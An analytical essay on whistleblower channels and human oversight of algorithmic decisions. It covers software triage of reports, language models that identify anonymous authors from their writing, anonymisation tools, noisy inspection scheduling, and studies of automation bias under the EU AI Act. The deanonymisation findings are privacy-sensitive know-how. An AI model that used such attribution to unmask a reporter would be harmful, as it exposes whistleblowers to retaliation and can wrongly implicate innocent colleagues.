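### The report nobody reads

Suppose a channel receives 1,000 reports, 40 of them serious. Software ranks 300 high, including 38 of the serious ones, and 700 low. Staff could read only the high group, skipping 70% of the reports and still finding 95% of the serious ones. Most managers would consider that a success, but staff would miss two serious reports, including Ines's.

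As a check, staff read a random 10% of the low group, or 70 reports. The chance that they miss both serious ones is

(630 ÷ 700) × (629 ÷ 699) = 0.81,

so they have about a 19% chance of finding either. They would need to read about 205 reports for an even chance, and about 540 for a 95% chance.

A sample that contains nothing serious is therefore weak evidence that the ranking works. Even if the software had put 20 serious reports in the low group, staff who read 70 reports from that group would find none of the 20 about 12% of the time. Samples become more useful as they accumulate. If the channel made the same two mistakes every year, five annual samples would have about a 65% chance of including at least one. Finding one might lead the firm to fix its software, but Ines would have waited years for an answer due within months.

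Somebody will read a report that software wrongly ranks high and discover the mistake, but if the software wrongly ranks Ines's report low, nothing happens, and the firm may never learn of the error unless she complains again. She can also go to a public authority, and the directive protects her if she goes public after the authority fails to take appropriate action in time.

Reading all 700 low-ranked reports at ten minutes each would take about 117 hours, or roughly three weeks of one person's time. I think a lift manufacturer should pay for that. An authority with 100,000 reports and the same proportions would need about seven people for a year, which is a real expense. But the directive requires countries to give their authorities adequate resources, and it doesn't exempt reports that a program ranks low.

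### How wording identifies an anonymous reporter

Ines could report anonymously, although each country decides whether firms must accept anonymous reports. If her employer later identifies her and retaliates, the directive still protects her. But no article expressly forbids someone who has properly received an anonymous report from trying to work out who wrote it.

*Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) shows how few details can identify a whistleblower. In its invented example, Jane Doe writes that after "our group meeting" on the fourth Tuesday of January, the head of a named group poured a toxin into a sink. She names no individuals, but "our" narrows the author down to perhaps five people. If only Jane stayed behind after the meeting, she has identified herself. A vaguer version, in which somebody poured a liquid into a container somewhere in the company,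 would leave nothing to investigate. Even that version could contain clues to who wrote it, such as a habitual spelling mistake or a word order that suggests a German or Dutch speaker.

People often miss such clues. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) compared how well researchers and language models could guess who wrote anonymous scientific text. The researchers' first guess was right 11% of the time, and the models reached 42%.

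Newer models can identify who wrote an anonymous text without a list of suspects. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names. The model had no web access, and it named the right person from a single review 55% of the time. Giving it a list of 3,672 reviewers' names raised its accuracy to 76% on a sample of 2,000 reviews. An employer has a similar list in its staff directory.

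Ines has some protection if she has written little online. In Desai and colleagues' study, the model named none of the reviewers who were completely unfamiliar to it. But they did not give the model writing samples, and Ines's employer may have years of her emails. In Staufer and colleagues' experiment, older attribution programs that had writing samples picked the right author out of 62 nearly 99% of the time.

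A wrong answer is also dangerous, because a manager who believes it could punish someone who reported nothing. Of the five models that Desai and colleagues compared, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported the highest average confidence but named the right conference reviewer only 5% of the time. The directive's ban on retaliation also covers people connected with the reporter, such as colleagues, which should include a wrongly suspected person, but that person would still have to find out why they were being punished.

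### Rewriting a report without ruining it

Staufer and colleagues built a tool for a whistleblower to use on her own text before she sends it. It first rates how much each word might reveal. Names and dates get the highest rating, misspelt or surprising words a medium one, and ordinary nouns and adjectives the lowest. She can then change these ratings, since an ordinary detail may identify her in a way only she would recognise, for example if nobody else stayed behind after a meeting. The tool replaces some risky words with broader ones, such as "vehicle" for "car", and removes or rephrases others. A language model then turns the edited text into fluent sentences in a neutral style.

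The researchers tested the tool on film reviews by 62 people. An attribution program identified the writer of 98.81% of the original texts and 31.22% of the most thoroughly disguised versions. This is a large improvement, but a blind guess would be right 1.6% of the time, so the disguised texts still contained a good deal of identifying information. The researchers also report that the tool preserved up to 73.1% of the meaning, by a standard measure of similarity, but this was in a different setting that disguised the writer less, so a whistleblower could not have had both results at once. The test used the tool's automatic ratings, so it does not show how much the writer's own changes help.

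Results on 127 cases from the European Court of Human Rights were more worrying. The tool hid 93% of the indirect identifiers but only 53% of the direct ones, partly because it missed case numbers. Sometimes the language model put a name back with a slightly different spelling. It also added about five new details, such as names or dates, to each case. Six of the rewritten cases mentioned people who were not in the originals, so a whistleblower who sent such a text without reading it might accuse a stranger.

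The researchers also tried the tool on a real whistleblower's testimony about a tax investigation. It removed the year in which he had opened the case, but it turned his grey hairs into "grey body covering". It also put "proper noun" in place of the office that had reversed a decision to bring charges, which removed an essential part of his complaint. They conclude that people need to edit the output, and they have not yet tested the tool with real users.

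Later work supports their doubts about simply deleting names. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, found that a commercial tool for removing personal identifiers failed to protect 74% of the information in a medical dataset. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, describe an AI agent that works out which features of a text give its author away and uses that reasoning to guide the rewriting. They report that this makes it harder to identify who wrote a news article. Paraphrasing with a current model also helps, but only partly. When Desai and colleagues used one to disguise a set of private peer reviews, two models' success at naming the authors fell from about 41% to 15%.

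A firm could use such a tool on the copy of the report that it shows Paul, while the authorised staff keep the original. To protect herself from those staff as well, Ines would have to rewrite the report before sending it, preferably on a device that her employer doesn't control.

### When an inspection gives the reporter away

Even a well-disguised report can expose its author if an inspection follows it. If a safety regulator arrives a week after Ines writes, and only four people knew about the certificates, Paul has a short list of suspects.

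*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) proposes a mathematical way to protect people who report wrongdoing. The regulator counts the reports about each organisation since its last inspection, adds random noise to each count, and inspects the organisation with the highest result. People at that organisation then can't be sure whether a report or the noise caused the visit.

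A number called δ (delta) sets the level of protection. No matter how Paul analyzes the record of inspections, he can raise his chance of correctly guessing whether a particular report exists by at most δ/2. If δ is 0.1 and he starts at 50%, he can reach at most 55%. If Ines files three reports, the limit rises to 65%.

A simpler method is to inspect a random organisation some of the time and the one with the most reports otherwise. Richter and Kusner prove that this is little better than chance. With ten organisations and δ at 0.1, it would miss the most-reported one at least 80% of the time, compared with 90% for a random choice. Noisy counts work much better once reports accumulate. For a single choice between two organisations, their formula implies an error rate of 43% if one leads by a single report, but only 4% if it leads by ten.

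The drawback is that a single report has little effect. With δ at 0.1, Ines's report can raise the chance of an inspection by at most ten percentage points, because a larger effect would reveal that she had reported. The method would be a poor substitute for the diligent follow-up that the directive requires, but a regulator might use it to schedule additional inspections. It also does not account for how serious each report is, and it depends on the regulator being trustworthy. Richter and Kusner have tested it only in simulations.

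### What American prosecutors ask

American prosecutors use the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) to judge how well a company tries to prevent and detect crime, which can affect whether they charge the company and what settlement they accept. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the document's questions about AI include how the company enforces accountability for AI and "what baseline of human decision-making is used to assess AI". Pillsbury, another law firm, reports that the official who announced the guidance said it covers AI in compliance programmes as well as in the rest of the business. Software that sorts reports to a company's hotline should therefore be covered.

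The question about a baseline is a reason to compare the software with what people would have done, but it doesn't require a company to have a person decide every case. Software that puts two of the 40 serious reports in the low group is an improvement if experienced staff would have misplaced four, but it makes the channel worse if they would have read all 1,000 reports and missed none.

It is uncertain whether the 2024 questions still apply in full. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the department adopted a single corporate enforcement policy to replace those of its separate branches. That policy mainly concerns leniency for companies that report their own misconduct, so it probably did not change the 2024 guidance. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the department still expects effective compliance programmes.

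The more important change came on 3 December, when the Department of Justice (2026) announced new guidance for judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", its term for AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes a nine-page memo that creates no new legal regime. The memo cites a White House accord under which companies should have rigorous internal controls and quickly find and fix problems. Officials also highlighted independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). The memo may replace the 2024 questions on AI or add to them, so a cautious company would prepare for both.

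### Evidence on sorting reports

A company that wanted to show prosecutors a human baseline would find little independent research to help it. Beri and Baker know of only a few empirical studies on any aspect of whistleblowing. Their study examines what makes people come forward. They don't cover how an office processes the reports, except to advise that it needs enough staff and money.

Surveys by companies that sell reporting software can't establish how many serious reports the software ranks too low. Customers can say how many hours it saved, but they don't know about these errors unless someone has read the low-ranked reports.

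A regulator could run a better test on old reports. Trained staff would read all of them without seeing the software's ranking and mark the serious ones. The regulator would then publish how many of those the software had ranked low. The test should also include reports that looked trivial at first and proved serious later, because staff and software may both have missed them.

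## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Testing software on old whistleblower reports would show how often it ranks a serious report too low, but not how staff act when they see the ranking first and have to decide whether to trust it. Researchers have studied that decision among judges, radiologists, recruiters and child-welfare workers, with conflicting results.

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A reviewer may notice many of the machine's mistakes and still make decisions less accurate overall, because she also changes some of its correct decisions. Or she may make decisions more accurate but leave them just as unfair to women or to an ethnic minority.

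### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, policies and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he argues that these documents assume people can do this well but rarely cite evidence for it. The most demanding ones require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the reviewer can override the system, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information. European regulators now ask for something close to this.

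Green thinks the evidence is against all three requirements. American judges can already override risk scores, and in several places they have often used that power to detain people who would have been released based on their scores. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when the output is wrong. People who see a risk score also tend to give risk more weight than other considerations, often without realising it.

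He also objects that a promise of human oversight helps an agency adopt a system it would otherwise struggle to defend. Austria's public employment service praised an algorithm for its objectivity and precision, but described it as a mere "second opinion" for staff to review when the public raised concerns. An agency that describes its algorithm in both ways can take credit when the algorithm is right and blame its staff when it is wrong.

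After Robert Williams was wrongfully arrested in Detroit, the companies that supplied the face recognition system similarly blamed the police investigation. The police chief agreed, calling it "sloppy", and noted that the detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible, because they introduced a poorly tested tool with low accuracy on Black faces in the American city with the largest share of Black residents. The investigation was also bad, but disciplining two officers did not change the software that other detectives would use.

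Green argues that if an agency trusts an algorithm so little that it wants staff to override it regularly, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. This is persuasive for a score that leads directly to a decision, but less so for a flag. When fraud is rare, most flags are wrong, so an agency expects its investigators to reject most of them and needs to know whether they reject the right ones.

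### Child-welfare staff who saw the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave child-protection staff false information about real families, which researchers could not ethically have done on purpose. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how the staff responded.

The county's call workers hear allegations of abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. From August 2016, their screens displayed a risk score between 1 and 20. If the model predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, the case also carried a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The fault made some database searches return zero, so parts of a family's history could be missing from the calculation. The researchers later worked out what each score should have been. Their data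 covered 11,802 cases in which a worker could choose whether to investigate.

The workers used the score. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but the share of the highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They did not rely on it alone. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those where the score was too low and only around 30% of the others. Visits to the families supported these choices. Social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

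Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the "mandatory" label and 57% of those that should not have had it. Below the top of the scale, they resisted inflated scores about as often as accurate ones. The results for inflated scores are more relevant to penalties, because a wrongly suspected person has, in effect, a score that is too high.

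The study cannot show whether workers noticed that a score was wrong. A worker who heard a caller describe a child in danger might have sent an investigator regardless of the score. That would protect the child but would not alert the county to a fault affecting other families. The "correct" score was also only a prediction, so a worker who departed from it was not necessarily mistaken.

Other professionals have done worse. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Green cites research on live face recognition in London, where police officers judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

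Training might reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (April 2026) reports an experiment in which people at the US Military Academy were less prone to this bias than the general public. The result is encouraging because older studies that Green cites found the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. But people at a military academy differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. The experiment also found that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is good. A course that only taught investigators to be suspicious of software could lead them to reject its correct results.

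### Why catching errors is not enough

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. The table shows what four reviewers might do with them.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 20% | 20 | 180 | 260 |
| Suspicious | 20% | 80 | 120 | 140 |
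| Selective | 8% | 60 | 20 | 60 |

The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that a reviewer rejects. The suspicious reviewer catches four in five of the system's errors, more than any other reviewer, but she also rejects so many correct recommendations that the final decisions contain more mistakes than if nobody had reviewed them. A reviewer improves accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are right. This gets harder as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to reject by mistake.

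Accuracy gives every mistake equal weight, but in penalty decisions some mistakes are often worse than others. If the suspicious reviewer's 80 corrections all spared innocent people, and the 120 correct decisions she overturned only let guilty people keep small sums, many people would prefer her to no reviewer.

The research broadly fits this arithmetic. Wilson and colleagues summarise a review by Vaccaro and others of more than 100 studies of people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses appeared in decision tasks. Combining the two made results worse when the AI was better than the people, and improved them when it was not.

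This is a demanding comparison. If an official is right 70% of the time, software 85% and the two together 80%, the official does 10 percentage points better with the software, but the software would do 5 points better alone. An agency deciding whether to buy the software will care about the first effect, while one deciding whether to keep the official will care about the second. AI systems have improved quickly, so there are probably now more tasks in which a reviewer who freely changes the output makes the results worse.

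### Two trials with judges

It is hard to find out whether a judge's bail decision was right. If she requires cash bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime after release. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided part of the problem. At randomly chosen hearings, judges received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores based on age and criminal history, with a bail recommendation; at the others, they decided without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* how to compare the two groups without knowing what every defendant would have done.

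Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the scores, judges release 750 of them without cash bail, of whom 600 stay out of trouble and 150 do not. With the scores, judges also release 750, but 620 stay out of trouble and 130 do not, which is 20 fewer mistaken releases. Because defendants were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. If judges released 20 more of these people, they must have imposed bail on 20 fewer. The scores have therefore prevented 40 mistakes, though nobody knows how many remain.

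In the real trial, the scores influenced judges but did not change their rate of mistakes. Judges agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases when they had not seen it and in about 75% when they had. Following the recommendation automatically would have produced significantly more mistakes about who would miss a court date or commit a violent crime, and it would have tended to impose cash bail on more people who did not need it.

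The judges did better than the tool whether or not they saw its advice, which is more favorable to human judgment than Green's argument would suggest. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a large language model made worse decisions than the judges. That model dates from 2024 or earlier, so the result is only weak evidence of how judges would compare with current models.

Judges elsewhere have done much worse. The economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail cases in which judges overrode an algorithm, and reported in 2023 that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in those cases. An average for the whole court would have hidden the other 10%, who did better than the algorithm and seem to have made more use of relevant information that it lacked.

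A newer trial in four Utah counties used the same assessment under different conditions. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests. The judges made these decisions from a computer file, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. The file contained the charges, a short sworn statement (usually from the arresting officer) and any criminal history the judge chose to look up. In cases chosen at random, it also contained the assessment.

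The tool recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. Judges who had not seen that recommendation still required cash bail from about 80% of the defendants in those cases, compared with about 72% for judges who had seen it. In Wisconsin, when the tool and the judge disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. Each place has its own rules for converting scores into recommendations, which may explain some of the difference. A human reviewer will not necessarily soften a harsh system or toughen a lenient one.

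Where the Utah judges imposed cash bail against a recommendation they had not seen, 14% of defendants were arrested or cited again within two years. Imai and colleagues warn that such raw figures cannot settle whether the judges were too strict. Bail may have prevented some crimes, and people cannot be rearrested while they are in jail.

Imai and colleagues also point out that an ordinary risk score estimates only what a defendant will do if the judge does not intervene, not how her decision would change that. Suppose two men each have a 40% chance of rearrest if released without bail. They would get the same score, even if cash bail would reduce the first man's chance to 10% and leave the second man's at 40%. Bail might even increase the risk for some defendants, for example if a man loses his job because he spends a week in jail. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would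 compare the likely results of each decision and account for the harm of detaining someone needlessly.

A reviewer can depart from a score without having misjudged the case. A judge may release a man with a high score because she doubts that bail would reduce his risk, and an investigator may close a well-founded file because the sum is small and the claimant has already repaid it. Researchers who count every departure from a score as an error would misclassify these decisions.

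### Do reviewers make outcomes fairer?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the test in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first recruited 528 people to act as applicants. Each did timed sums, which stood in for a job, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if they picked people who had performed well. About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this last group that relying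 on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals were no less likely to follow the discriminatory AI's advice than the fair AI's. Those without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The discriminatory AI also led professionals to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not remove nationality bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

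Even when the software graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they were not following it blindly. But a weak influence can matter if it always pushes in the same direction. For example, a recruiter might, without advice, choose the woman over the man in 53 of 100 pairs. If biased advice changes her mind in six of those 53, she chooses the woman in only 47 pairs and her overall preference reverses, even though she could truthfully say she made up her own mind almost every time.

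In the researchers' own tests, the discriminatory models were more accurate than the fair ones, predicting performance correctly about 91% of the time compared with about 85%. Most professionals would have earned more by following either AI in every case, so someone who rejected biased advice on principle could expect to lose money. Real employers and agencies may reward staff in a similar way. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

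Reviewers' own prejudices can also matter. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whom Gaudeul and colleagues cite, tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it agrees with a stereotype. They gave people predictions of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert, so the experiment found no automation bias of that kind. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from software or a person.

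The same researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants and did not find selective adherence. They ran it soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which had brought down the government and made officials unusually aware of discrimination. It would be optimistic to expect the same result from officials without that recent experience.

Field evidence is also mixed. Green cites American studies in which judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' overrides added to racial disparities. After the county began using the score, workers investigated a slightly smaller share of cases involving Black children and a slightly larger share of cases involving white children. People can also make a system fairer. Recruiters who first looked through an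 AI's suggested candidates and then searched for more by hand have produced lists with a fairer balance of men and women than recruiters or the AI produced alone.

### Why the results differ

Access to a second source probably explains much of why some reviewers caught the machine's mistakes and others did not. The Allegheny workers could hear the caller and open the county's records, which held the correct family history even when the score did not reflect it. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this a key reason for the workers' success. The radiologists had only the image that the AI had already assessed. Payroll records could have given the British tax staff who stopped child benefit a second source too.

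Whether reviewers catch an error also depends on whether they can see it. If a system records no previous allegations against a parent and the file contains three, anyone who opens the file can see the mistake, but nobody can tell by looking at a defendant that his 30% risk of rearrest should have been 20%. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks with a checkable answer, such as diagnosing a patient, and algorithm aversion in predictions about what people will do. A match to a sanctions list or a claim of overpayment can be checked, so a careful reviewer has a real chance of correcting a mistake, but she may also be more inclined to trust the machine.

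Showing reviewers more information does not always help. The Allegheny tool displayed a score without the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing workers those facts might have helped them discover the fault, but might equally have led them to trust the summary and stop opening the original records.

People learn to judge a system by finding out when it was wrong. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they lacked this feedback at work and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. In penalty work, the feedback is also lopsided. An investigator who clears a claimant may well be told if the claimant later turns out to be a fraudster. But if she penalises an innocent claimant who is too frightened or tired to appeal, she will probably count the case as a success.

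The consequences reviewers face can make them more or less willing to correct a system. Earlier research suggests that people who must answer for their decisions show less automation bias. But the EDPS warns that operators may be afraid to override a system in case it proves to be right. A child-welfare worker who ignores a high score risks being blamed if the child is harmed, while an unnecessary investigation has few consequences for her. That could be why the Allegheny workers corrected low scores more readily than high ones, although the study did not test this explanation. A fraud investigator under pressure to recover money may be similarly reluctant to close a file.

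Time pressure and complicated tasks also make people rely more on software. A reviewer who notices a mistake also needs the power to act on it. In 2020 England's exams regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the regulator had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

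### The laboratory and the full caseload

Laboratory experiments are good at establishing causes. The Joint Research Centre randomly gave professionals either biased or fair advice, so the advice must explain the difference in how the two groups treated women. The researchers also knew how each applicant had actually performed, whereas an agency seldom knows the truth about its own cases so reliably.

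These results are much weaker evidence of how often a working investigator makes mistakes. Each participant made 12 choices, earned around €5 and had no manager. Suppose an investigator has 40 flagged files to clear in an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes each. She may have to find a missing payslip, telephone an employer who doesn't answer and meet a weekly target. She could easily do worse than the participants because she is tired and rushed. She could also do better, because she knows the benefit rules, can ask for more evidence and realises that a real person may lose their income.

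Field studies have the opposite weakness. The judges in Wisconsin and Utah and the call workers in Allegheny County were making real decisions, but researchers could not observe what would have happened if those decisions had been different. Bail and child protection decisions also depend on predictions, whereas a fraud investigator can often check what has already happened. She should therefore have a better chance of catching a mistake if she has time to look.

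Neither kind of study follows the same reviewers for long. Green cites long-standing research that people can lose skills when a machine takes over part of their work. The Allegheny workers had all learned to read the county's records before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who started later would do as well. An agency that has used fraud scores for ten years may employ few investigators who have ever chosen a case without them.

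## How should a system be designed so that review works?

Investigators who have never chosen a case without a fraud score are unlikely to notice when the score is wrong, unless their agency designs the screen, the training and the working day to help them. The EU's AI Act will make some of these measures compulsory for "high-risk" systems. It divides the duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds its own system normally has both sets of duties.

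### What the provider builds and the deployer supplies

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen, such as a caseworker treating a fraud flag as proof. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The safeguards must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

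The provider must also enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

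Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a modest goal, because professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed discriminatory advice despite a warning.

Designers also have to decide on the system's "safe state", meaning what should happen when someone halts it. A factory robot is usually safe once it stops moving. But if an agency halts software that controls benefit payments, the safe result for claimants is that their payments continue, so a stop button that froze everything would harm them.

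Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and alert the provider or distributor and the supervising authority. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is not in the EU's register.

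The article does not require an agency to give reviewers enough time, so an agency might claim that it had given a trained reviewer all the "support" she needed even if she had 100 flags to clear by five o'clock. Six months is a short time to keep logs if a claimant's appeal takes nine, so an agency should keep them for longer where data protection law allows. The automatic logs may show only what the software did, so the agency needs a separate record of what the reviewer considered.

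### Which systems are high-risk?

Statewatch's *Annex I* shows that the Act's high-risk uses include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The copy of the list on artificialintelligenceact.eu also includes AI used to decide whether to promote workers or end their contracts, to allocate tasks according to their behaviour or traits, and to monitor their performance. A rider score like Foodinho's would probably count as high-risk.

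A system can be high-risk under the AI Act even if a human makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and leaves the decision to a case handler. The Commission considers this software high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The Act therefore covers the early stage of an investigation, which the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions mostly does not cover.

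Tools that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt. The Commission's examples include software that translates applications or summarises medical reports for a case handler who must still review the relevant information in them. The second exemption makes sense only while staff keep opening the reports. If they come to rely on the summary, the tool has much more influence than a preparatory tool is supposed to have.

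In policing, the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* counts AI as high-risk if it assesses the reliability of evidence, estimates whether an offender will reoffend, or profiles possible suspects. It excludes speed cameras, number plate readers that look for particular vehicles, and customs checks on goods. It also excludes software that looks for money laundering only in patterns of transactions, but would include such software if it also assessed personal characteristics.

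Under Recital 59 in the Act's preamble, AI intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities does not count as a high-risk law enforcement system. These duties may therefore not apply to software that selects tax returns for routine checks. A tax authority that pays a childcare allowance, as the Dutch one did, should still have to comply when it uses AI to decide who keeps it, because the high-risk list covers benefits separately.

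Marek's parking permit may fall outside the list. The preamble to a 2026 amending regulation gives risk-scoring tools for public permits as an example of AI systems that are not high-risk. None of the list's headings obviously covers a bank's sanctions screening either.

The classification could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

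### The delay to December 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties for the uses described above, and the two-person check on biometric matches, to 2 December 2027.

Systems already on the market or in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits agency that installs fraud software in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. A private employer that keeps an unchanged system has no deadline, which seems hard to justify if the system helps decide whom to dismiss.

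One reason for the delay is that the harmonised technical standards are late. These are documents from European standards bodies that turn general legal duties into detailed specifications, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The amending regulation also cites slow progress in setting up national authorities. It requires the Commission to issue guidelines on several articles, including Article 14 and Article 26, but sets no deadline. Until the standards and guidelines arrive, each provider has to work out for itself how a screen should present a fraud score.

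The same regulation relaxed a more general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. High-risk systems must still have trained overseers.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues (2024) proposed a more demanding test, under which a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises these conditions.

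A reviewer needs causal power, the ability to change what happens. The Australian officials who looked into jobseekers' excuses lacked it, because the system cancelled the benefit as soon as they recorded a failure. A reviewer also needs epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and reduce it. An official who can see someone's bank balance but not their compensation payment lacks this access.

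The third condition is self-control. Faas and colleagues explain this as being in charge of one's own actions, which a tired or drunk overseer is not. The EDPS calls this condition "agency" and points out that staff cannot exercise it if they fear the consequences of overriding the system. Tiredness and fear are both worth checking for, because an organisation would need shorter shifts to deal with tiredness and secure jobs to deal with fear.

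Finally, the reviewer must have fitting intentions, meaning she is motivated to do the job properly. An employer can undermine that motivation, and the EDPS gives Robodebt as an example. Staff who processed debt notices could in theory have overridden them, but management valued volume over accuracy, and many notices went out without proper review.

The four conditions come from an analysis of what oversight involves, and no experiment has shown that they are sufficient. They are still a useful checklist because meeting one condition well does not make up for missing another. For example, an officer who is rested and well-meaning still can't clear Ellie's debt without the payslips.

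The EDPS holds the organisation responsible for creating these conditions. It recommends stable contracts, fair pay, healthy hours and enough time for each review. Before blaming an overseer for missing an error, the organisation should look for causes such as too many alerts.

### Workshops with people checking an AI's marks

Faas and colleagues ran workshops to find out what overseers themselves need, with four groups of three people from computer science and psychology. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises, with 41 student answers to each. Checking every answer left about 15 seconds for each.

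Many participants tried this and found it frustrating and ineffective. They were happier when they worked out where the AI was weak and looked for marks it had wrongly awarded, or when they focused on borderline answers. Some chose the tests they found easiest and most enjoyable to grade.

In the discussion that followed, the groups said overseers need to understand their responsibilities clearly, see how the AI reached its decisions, contribute meaningfully to the work, and have contact with other overseers and with the AI. In a second session, they designed screens on paper. The researchers drew up 12 considerations for designers from the results and a theory of what makes work satisfying.

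The workshops show what a few people wanted after a short exercise, not whether the screens they designed would help anyone catch more errors. Investigators also have less freedom than these graders. They can't skip a dull file if someone may lose her income because of it, and the British regulator expects a human to review every case. If reviewers get too many flags to read properly, the agency should send them fewer or hire more reviewers.

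### Reviewing one fraud flag

Nadia, an invented claimant in an EU country, receives a housing benefit. AI software flags her because an employer's records show it paid her wages in March, when she had reported having no work. The employer was paying her late for work she did in January, before she claimed the benefit. The benefit counts wages by the date of the work, so she owes nothing.

Elena, an investigator, receives the flag. The table sets out a procedure she and her agency could follow, and the support for each step.

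| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Elena reads the evidence and writes down a first view before she sees the score | Some research, mainly in medicine |
| The screen gives the reasons for the flag and the system's limits | Experiments on explanations conflict |
| Elena asks for Nadia's account before any payment stops | Judgement, based on past cases |
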